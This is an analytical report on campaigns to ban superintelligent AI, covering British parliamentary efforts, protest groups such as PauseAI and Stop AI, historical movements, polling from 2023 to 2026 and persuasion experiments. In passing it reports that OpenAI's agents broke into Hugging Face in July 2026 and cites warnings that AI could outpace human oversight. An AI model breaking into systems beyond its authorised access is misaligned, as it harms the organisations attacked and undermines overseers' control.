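Ministers had long been noncommittal. On 29 October 2025 a peer asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Baroness Lloyd's reply of 12 November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), began by acknowledging "considerable debate and uncertainty" and said that people must take the possibility of such systems seriously. Three weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, opened his answer to another question with the same sentence, according to Parallel Parliament. When peers pressed the government in a Lords exchange reported by Westminster Brief, the minister responding declined to speculate about future legislation.

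By August 2026 Narayan had shifted his position slightly. Britain relied on voluntary agreements under which companies let its AI Security Institute test models before release, and he told Reuters that binding rules could follow if those agreements stopped protecting the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* counts the remark among the clearest signs that ministers were prepared to legislate. The remark included no date and no test for when the voluntary system would have failed.

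The government gave Sobel's bill a firmer answer on the day he introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support a ban, though it was "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. They asked him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

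The letter is better evidence of support than the 125 signatures, because these politicians asked for the ban itself. If all of them had also signed the earlier statement, at most about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were willing to ask for a ban. But the letter came after a summer of accidents, so it can't be credited to the briefings alone. Sobel, defending his bill in writing that month, still described the coalition as "over 125 parliamentarians", so either it had hardly grown since May or he was using an old figure.

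Much of the campaign in Parliament also depends on Sobel. He moved the shutdown clause and introduced the bill. He also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published a report on 14 September calling for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* describes it as a cross-party report. The committee focused mostly on privacy, discrimination and redress, so it did not endorse a ban on superintelligence. But a sympathetic chairman makes it easier to get such a subject on the agenda.

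The government, not backbenchers, controls most of the time in the Commons, and ControlAI has had little access to ministers. lgonza and the co-author searched official records from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, companies outnumbered everybody else by 8.7 to 1. They warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI had chosen to brief Parliament and nobody publishes a list of MPs' meetings. Still, the difference in access may help explain how the campaign could collect 125 signatures and be refused.

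The bill's second reading, at which MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. The commentary in Mondaq predicted that the bill would go little further without the government's support, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says such bills rarely succeed because parliamentary time is short. MPs apparently never reached the bill that day. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier.

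Lake, a co-sponsor of the shutdown clause, planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on developing "runaway machine intelligence". His debate used Commons time reserved for subjects chosen by backbenchers. Such debates put pressure on ministers but cannot create laws.

On 30 November Burnham went further on AI than any previous British prime minister, telling the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute wrote that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute was highly uncertain about this. He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester compact" among the G20 countries. Associated Press' *UK's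 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives November 2027 as the planned signing date. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham did not propose a ban on superintelligence, a limit on computing power or any British law.

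The signatories of September's letter got part of what they wanted. Burnham agreed to use the G20 presidency and now describes the danger much as they do, but he does not accept their remedy. His compact also needs the agreement of governments that may not want it. President Trump wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who attributed Burnham's change of mind to a cyberattack on the welfare ministry and the institute's letter. By early December the UK campaign had won endorsements, but its amendment had failed, the government opposed its bill, and Britain had no binding limit on frontier AI.

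### Protest

PauseAI also contacts politicians, but it began as a protest group and can be compared with much older movements. Its demonstrations started very small and have grown. In May 2024, shortly before an AI summit in Seoul, supporters protested in 13 countries, with about 20 people at the London protest. In June 2025 about 60 gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and staged a mock trial, accusing the company of breaking its promises on safety testing. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that a couple of hundred people marched past the AI companies' offices in King's Cross, in a protest organized by PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug.

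The mock trial drew about 60 protesters, too few to frighten a government, but a small demonstration may still provide an occasion for other action. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by PauseAI, that accused Google of violating its safety commitments. PauseAI had also written to them directly, so the protest may have contributed only a news story to attach to the letter.

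Stop AI prefers to blockade OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, where police arrested three people in February 2025. The defendants wanted a trial so they could argue that they had acted to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a former member of the group allegedly threatened violence. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, but for a few days news coverage focused on the alleged threat instead of the danger of AI.

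European protests against genetically modified crops are the best precedent for a small movement that wants to stop a technology. The first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Activists tore up test fields, and campaigners pressed supermarkets to remove modified ingredients, which several big British chains did by 1999. That June, five EU governments announced that they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. Charlie Harrison, who examined the episode in 2023 for lessons about pausing AI, thought protest had helped bring this about.

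The crop campaigners had advantages that AI campaigners lack. A company needed official permission for each new crop, so a minority of governments could produce a moratorium by refusing to vote yes. AI developers need no such permission, so campaigners must first get a law passed that requires it. Supermarkets could also drop modified ingredients at little cost, because ordinary soya was available and shoppers saw no benefit in the modified kind. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots and would notice if they lost them. MIRI's proposal avoids part of this difficulty by letting people keep current applications.

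The crop protests also suggest that breaking the law does not always repel the public. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists, including the organization's British director, Lord Melchett, cut down a field of modified maize in Norfolk. The following year a jury acquitted all 28 defendants of criminal damage. Many people already disliked the crops, and the protesters damaged the thing they objected to. Stop AI also blockades the company it objects to, but far fewer people share its belief that OpenAI should not exist.

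The American campaign for a nuclear freeze had the mass support that PauseAI lacks and still failed to get its demand. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons under a verifiable agreement, much as MIRI wants the United States and China to halt frontier AI. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, roughly 5,000 times as many as marched in King's Cross. That November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that put it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate refused to pass one. New American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in 1984, carrying 49 states.

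Many people who voted for the freeze evidently did not choose a president on that issue. AI campaigners face the same problem of salience. Yet Reagan softened his language about nuclear war while the movement was strong, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, including those new ones. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed, because by then the Soviet Union had a much more flexible leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A campaigner who would have called the movement a failure in 1984 could reasonably have claimed part of a success by 1987.

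Research on climate protest and other recent movements addresses disruption more directly. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the social scientists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described various protests to volunteers and measured their reactions. Extreme tactics, such as blocking motorways or damaging property, reduced support for the movement, even among people sympathetic to the cause, because people felt they had less in common with the protesters. The dilemma is that the same tactics attract the most press coverage.

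A disruptive group may help its more moderate allies. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Stop AI might do the same for PauseAI or ControlAI. But almost everyone in Britain has heard of Friends of the Earth and could tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. Most people have never heard of any AI safety group, so they may take the most alarming one as typical. The effect was also small, and the survey had no comparison group that was not exposed to the blockade.

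The political scientist Omar Wasow found that, in the 1960s, nonviolent civil rights protests moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. The attack that Transformer described in 2026, which some outsiders celebrated, is the kind of act most likely to harm the cause. PauseAI and Stop AI cannot prevent every sympathizer from committing violence, but they can condemn it quickly, as most people in AI safety did after that attack.

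### What earlier movements cannot show

A campaign may not have caused the law it sought, even if that law passes. The Big Ask coincided with David Cameron's attempt to make the Conservative Party look greener, and both main parties soon wanted credit for a climate law. When MPs passed the bill, only three voted against it. ControlAI has supporters in several parties, but no party leader is yet competing with Burnham to be toughest on superintelligence.

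The order of events can also make protests look more influential than they were. Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of central London in April 2019, the Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and Parliament adopted the net zero target in June. But ministers had asked their official climate advisers about such a target in October 2018, before the group held its first protest. The blockades may have made the advice easier to adopt, though they did not start the process. It will be similarly hard to tell what led to Burnham's compact, because ControlAI's letter, the summer's break-ins and the AI Security Institute's warning all came within five months.

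Past campaigns also differ from this one in ways that could matter more than tactics. Britain could limit its own emissions without waiting for other countries, and it gained some standing by going first, but a British ban on superintelligence would have little effect unless the United States and China joined in. AI campaigners, however, got vivid evidence from the summer's incidents far earlier than most climate campaigners did. There are perhaps a dozen usable precedents, and they differ from one another in at least as many ways, so an advocate of almost any strategy can find a movement that supports it.

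Cases that differ only by chance provide better evidence. On 15 April 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States, and it rained in some places. Andreas Madestam and three other economists compared areas where rain kept people at home with similar areas that stayed dry. In the dry areas, Republicans gained more votes at the next congressional election, and the local representatives voted more conservatively. Because the weather varied by chance, the rallies very probably caused these differences.

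ControlAI could run a similar test without relying on rainfall. Three people cannot brief 650 MPs at once, so the staff could draw lots to decide whom to approach first, then compare those MPs with the rest after six months. They could count how many in each group had signed the letter, asked a question about superintelligence or attended Lake's debate. This would show whether briefings change what MPs do, but not whether those MPs can change what the government does, because there is only one government to observe.

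## Opinion surveys from 2023 to 2026

The politicians whom ControlAI and MIRI brief want to know what their voters think, and pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023. Campaigners who quote the results often fail to distinguish between agreeing that AI is dangerous, supporting a pause or ban when a pollster suggests one, and caring enough about AI to change one's vote. People can do the first two and still vote on other issues.

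Tracking changes in opinion requires asking the same question in the same words at several dates, because a small change in wording can move a result further than three years of events. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, calls such data on AI rare. Three American survey questions come closest to providing it. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. The polling company YouGov (2026) asks how much people worry that AI will end the human race. Gallup (2026) asks people every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words.

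| Question | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more concerned or more excited | December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% more concerned than excited |
| Same question | July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| Same question | August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| Same question | June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |
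| Same question | June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% |
| YouGov: how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% very or somewhat concerned (19% very) |
| Same question | November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% (18% very) |
| Same question | November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| Same question | June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% (16% very) |
| Same question | March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% (18% very) |
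| Gallup: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | Monthly, January–July 2026 | 1,200 in July | Under 0.5% named computers or technology, except in April (1%) |

### Concern about AI

In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following summer. Later figures have all been between 50% and 52%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. A 2021 survey found 37%, but its question began with a longer explanation of what AI does.

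The turn to advocacy can hardly have caused that rise. In August 2023 PauseAI was three months old, and the head of MIRI's new communications team had not yet started full time. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article and the extinction statement did appear in those months, so campaigners may have contributed, but tens of millions of people also tried ChatGPT over the same period. The figure did not change noticeably over the next three years, when the new groups were at work. Concern might have faded without them, but by June 2026 there was little evidence that campaigning had raised it.

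The extinction question is closer to what MIRI warns about, and concern on it fell before recovering. YouGov first asked it in April 2023, as the last of three questions about AI, which may have raised the answers a little. That month 46% were concerned. The share fell to 43% in November (YouGov 2023) and to 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. With about 1,100 people in each survey, a difference of less than five or six points between surveys may be chance. The fall to 36% is therefore real, the rise in spring 2025 probably is too, and the further two-point rise by April 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance. The recovery came before MIRI published its book and before the accidents of 2026.

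The share of people who said they were not very or not at all concerned about extinction fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in April 2026, while the share who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%. Most of those who stopped being unconcerned seem to have become unsure rather than concerned.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Overall concern has probably risen above April's 45%, though some of the change among liberals may have come before the summer. Belrose's fear that AI would become a culture war issue looks more reasonable than it did when MIRI's book appeared. Other polls that month found less division. In one for Politico, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and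 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views did not closely follow party or age. Liberals may be reacting as much to President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, as to AI itself.

### How dangerous, and in what way

The autumn polls gave higher figures for danger than the older series, but they worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In a Politico poll run from 13 to 15 September by the London firm Public First (unrelated to the American campaign group Public First Action), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Three months earlier, only 27% of voters in another poll thought AI was likely to cause extinction. The summer's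 events may explain part of the difference, but it is also much easier to agree that one is "concerned about a potential threat" than that extinction is "likely".

In a Yahoo poll from October 2025, reported by Android Central, most Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, and 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of the sample must have called both outcomes likely. The two views are not strictly contradictory, but campaigners who quote the first figure seldom mention the second. Many people seem to agree with each statement when asked about it, and "likely" can mean different things.

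Far fewer Americans are very concerned about extinction than about more familiar dangers. In an April 2026 YouGov survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions and 45% about the loss of jobs. On a separate question, only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, quoted by the university's poll, concluded that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. So a majority who say AI is dangerous includes many people who want something done about fake videos and may welcome a law that does nothing about superintelligence.

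### Support for a pause or a ban

Support for limits shrinks as the limit becomes more specific. Three-quarters of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in April 2026, and in September 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Politico's pollsters made people choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and letting it continue, and 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Most people in a CBS News poll wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether.

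A similar difference appeared in 2023, when pollsters asked about the pause letter. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause, depending on the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, described the proposal more neutrally that April and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Support exceeded opposition in both organizations' polls, but it was 7 to 10 points lower with the more neutral description.

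Campaigners commission polls too, and they choose both the questions and the results they publicize. The AI Policy Institute announced in the summer of 2023 that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Independent pollsters have since found similar results, including the October figures of 64% and 8%. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

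| Who commissioned the poll | Date and sample | What people could endorse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026; 1,099 | More regulation of AI | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute (campaigner) | July 2023; about 1,000 | Slowing AI down | 72% |
| AP and NORC | October 2026 | The view that AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
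| Future of Life Institute (campaigner) | Autumn 2025; 2,000 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |
| Politico | September 2026; 2,064 | Pausing AI development to reduce the risks | 48% |
| CBS News | September 2026; 2,051 | Stopping AI altogether | Very few |

The institute's 64% is well above Politico's 48%, probably because the questions differed. The institute asked only about superhuman AI and included the condition of safety in the answer, and hardly anyone wants an unsafe superintelligence. Politico asked about AI development in general, which includes chatbots that people already use. The institute's figure therefore fits its own demand for a conditional prohibition well, but it is poor evidence for a general halt. Wording seems to matter more than the sponsor in these two pairs of polls, though they can't rule out that sponsors influence results.

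People also want other things at least as much as a pause. Most of those polled for CBS News thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. That fits with their wish to slow down only if China slows down even more, which is roughly what an international agreement would have to achieve. More likely, many respondents hadn't considered the two questions together. A candidate who opposes a pause would certainly remind them of China, so a poll that leaves China out overstates the support that would remain after an election campaign.

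According to The Blaze, 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted a pause and 40% wanted AI to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of Harris voters. Supporters of a pause would therefore have only a narrow lead in a conservative district, even before opponents spent any money.

### How much it weighs

Almost nobody names AI when pollsters ask Americans what the country's biggest problem is. In six of the first seven months of 2026, fewer than one American in 200 gave Gallup an answer about computers or technology. In July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fewer than six of 1,200 respondents did, while 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% immigration. Some people who worry about AI may have said "jobs" and been counted in another category. In November, 20% named the cost of living or inflation and 16% the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність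 ситуацією у США впала до 18%*, a Ukrainian report on Gallup's results.

The gap between how many people fear AI and how many treat it as a priority is clearest in a poll that asked the same people about both. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who feared extinction. The other 4% who ranked AI that high must mostly have had other reasons, such as jobs.

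These answers are hard to take at face value, since someone who expected extinction would surely rank it above petrol prices. Respondents may have thought it was far away or that politicians couldn't prevent it, or they may not have believed their answers very firmly. Campaigners have a different task in each case. If people think nothing can be done, they need to hear about a workable plan such as the off switch, and more warnings may only make them feel helpless.

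People give AI much more weight when a survey lists it among the issues. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) surveyed 5,062 adults around 1 October and found that half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 48% for people being unable to find work, 73% for food and consumer prices, and 74% for fuel. Because the question was about the economy, the figure reflects fears about work more than fears about rogue AI.

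The same survey shows that public concern about an issue can change quickly. The share of respondents who were very concerned about fuel prices rose from 43% in January, before the military conflict with Iran, to 74% in October. The war raised concern more in those nine months than a campaign could have. Bourgon and robo wanted to prepare for this kind of opportunity, although a break-in at an AI company would not affect the public within days, as a rise in petrol prices affects drivers.

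Climate change may be a more realistic model for a danger that people accept but don't vote on. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that it came last of eleven issues in an October poll of 1,057 registered voters, after decades of campaigning. 29% called it extremely important to their vote, while the economy and healthcare tied for first at 50%. This suggests that groups such as PauseAI have more to gain from making people who already think AI is risky care about it when they vote than from persuading more people of the risk. The midterm results are a better test of whether anyone managed that.

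### Britain and the European Union

American figures may mislead campaigners elsewhere. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew had asked about it. About half of adults in Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited, close to the American level, compared with only 16% in South Korea. This was a single round of surveys, so it doesn't show whether opinion in Europe followed the same trend as in the United States.

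In Britain, YouGov used an AI interviewer in 2026 to let people describe their worries about AI at length. Of those interviewed, 32% brought up misuse such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% mentioned ethics, fairness or the effect on society. As in the United States, people raised criminal use of AI far more often than rogue AI. A single set of interviews cannot show whether concern has changed, so ControlAI cannot cite these as evidence of rising British concern when it briefs MPs. Claims that most people want a pause may also rest on polling from other countries.

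### Reading the curve against the calendar

Concern rose in 2023. After that, general concern stayed level in one series, while fear of extinction dipped and came back in the other. The polls of autumn 2026 suggest another rise, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes one, but few of these polls repeat an earlier question word for word. Campaigns, accidents, fears about jobs and anger about data centers could all have contributed.

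The evidence of a steady rise is strongest for fears about jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Pew both recorded large increases in the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce employment. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that workers' fears for their own jobs also grew between 2025 and 2026.

| Question | Earlier | Latest | Change in points |
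|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
| Saad: workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) | +7 |
| YouGov: workers concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay | 35% (July 2023) | 36% (March–April 2026) | +1 |

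Worry about jobs rose more for the country as a whole than for people's own jobs, which is common when people learn about a danger from the news. Pew Research Center's jobs question rose 7 points, while its main measure of general concern about AI moved by one point. Either the people who became worried about jobs were already concerned about AI, or the main question doesn't capture worry about losing jobs.

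Data centers featured in major races before the midterms, according to AP, and residents who object to one usually complain about electricity bills, water and noise. Someone with these complaints and someone who has read MIRI's book can both truthfully answer that AI makes them more concerned than excited, so the survey results don't distinguish between them.

The timing of the autumn polls is consistent with accidents having changed public opinion, but also with almost any other explanation. The latest complete figures in the two long series date from April and June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. By mid-September people had heard about the break-in, the open letter by employees of the laboratories, Coxon's resignation and the public debate about slowing down that followed it. Politico's pollsters began work five days after Coxon resigned. Weekly polls with the same wording could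 have helped, since a jump in the second week of September would be evidence against July's accident as the cause. They still could not have separated the effect of Coxon's post from that of the interviews MIRI's staff gave about it.

Asking people what changed their minds would not settle the question, since many don't know. Comparing those who had heard of Coxon with those who hadn't would not help much either, because people who already worry about AI read more about it. Only a randomized test could show how a particular message affects opinion.

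## Experiments on what changes people's minds about AI risk

Unlike a survey, a randomized experiment can show that a message changed people's minds, because chance decides who sees it. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 1,000 of 2,000 participants to watch a film about AI risk, and the rest, the control group, to watch one about gardening. The two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of worriers, Republicans and people who have just lost a job, and will also be similar in ways nobody thought to ask about. If 55% of the AI film's viewers and 45% of the control group then favour a pause, the AI film caused the 10-point difference, give or take about four points for chance.

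Many tests of messages about AI have no control group. Researchers ask people a question, show them an article and ask the question again. They can't tell whether a person changed their answer because the article was persuasive, because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or because the first question set them thinking.

Even a well-run randomized experiment leaves out much of what a campaign has to do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experimenters usually pay people to read the message, so they mostly measure acceptance, while in daily life most people scroll past. The effect may also fade within weeks, opponents may reply, and people who change their survey answers may never act on their new views.

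### Before-and-after tests

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of AI risk, ran two rounds of before-and-after tests as AI was becoming news. In December 2022 its researchers recruited 500 American and Dutch adults and showed each an article or a video. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that their average estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

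In April 2023 the researchers tested seven newer items on Americans, with about 50 people per item. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, Yudkowsky's TIME article raised its readers' estimate by 11 points, more than any other item, and their concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Another TIME article and one from Fox News each raised the estimate by about 4 points. The roughly 50 people who read Yudkowsky's article are better evidence about the effect of his tone than one forum commenter's four friends, but their average could have risen even if the article put some of them off.

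The researchers also asked about the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute had just proposed. Averaged over all items, the share who said yes to a pause by the laboratories rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose one rose from 22% to 35%, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*. Other polls that spring found majorities for a pause, but the Observatory also let people answer "maybe", and many did. Support ended highest, at 54%, among people who saw the CNN and CNBC items, in which academics called for a pause. With 50 people per item, each result can be off by about 14 points in either direction, so most of the differences between items may be due to chance. A reader commented that participants from Prolific, the website the Observatory used, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74%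 had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Soares, MIRI's president, took part in a similar test at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He gave a 13-minute talk about his and Yudkowsky's book, then took questions for about 45 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and afterwards. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies carried on unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but only because people chose from broad ranges and the middle person moved up by one range. About three in five did not change their estimate.

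People who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who knew a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read safety articles also changed little. They became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to show that the articles had any effect. These results fit MIRI's expectation in 2024 that it would not win over most recognized experts.

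The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a lecture on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to raise their answers after the talk. Soares also had an interest in the result.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 79% then said they were more concerned. The pilot had no earlier answers to compare these with, so the figure may partly reflect politeness.

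### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings even when they work, because they think the warnings divert attention from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal Nature, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, successful advocacy could do harm, which would count against claim (D), that the turn to advocacy would not do more harm than good.

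Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with opening lines about extinction and similar catastrophes, about present harms, or about the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

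If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the group that read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how far that group's ratings were above or below the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, enough that some differences will look real by chance, so they also corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
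|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | Yes |
| Same | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | Yes |
| Same | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Same | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| Same | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| Same | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
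| Same | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | No |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more possible. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step while the rest stayed put. Worry about present harms fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, which is the only figure that supports the critics, but the fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. Everywhere else, this worry stayed level or rose slightly. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

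Supporters of extinction warnings welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't quite show that, because they measured worry, while the editors of Nature also wanted action on present risks. Parliaments have limited time, so a bill on superintelligence could displace one on deepfakes even if voters worry about both. Some people also see the concerns as competing. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 26% of those polled disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and that 36% of this group said other priorities mattered more, particularly climate change. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or’".

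### Extinction against nearer harms

Other researchers have asked which warning is most likely to make people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first overall, those about children second and those about existential risk last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

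This method measures which messages people prefer, not how the messages affect them. The messages about jobs may have won because most people already worry about jobs, and if so, those messages might change few minds. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and mental health scored badly mainly because of one, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real. The researchers' focus groups also complicate the result, because people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the remedy and saw retraining as their own responsibility.

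Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a more demanding test in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, describes it as a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The researchers then measured how willing they were to act, using an index out of 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

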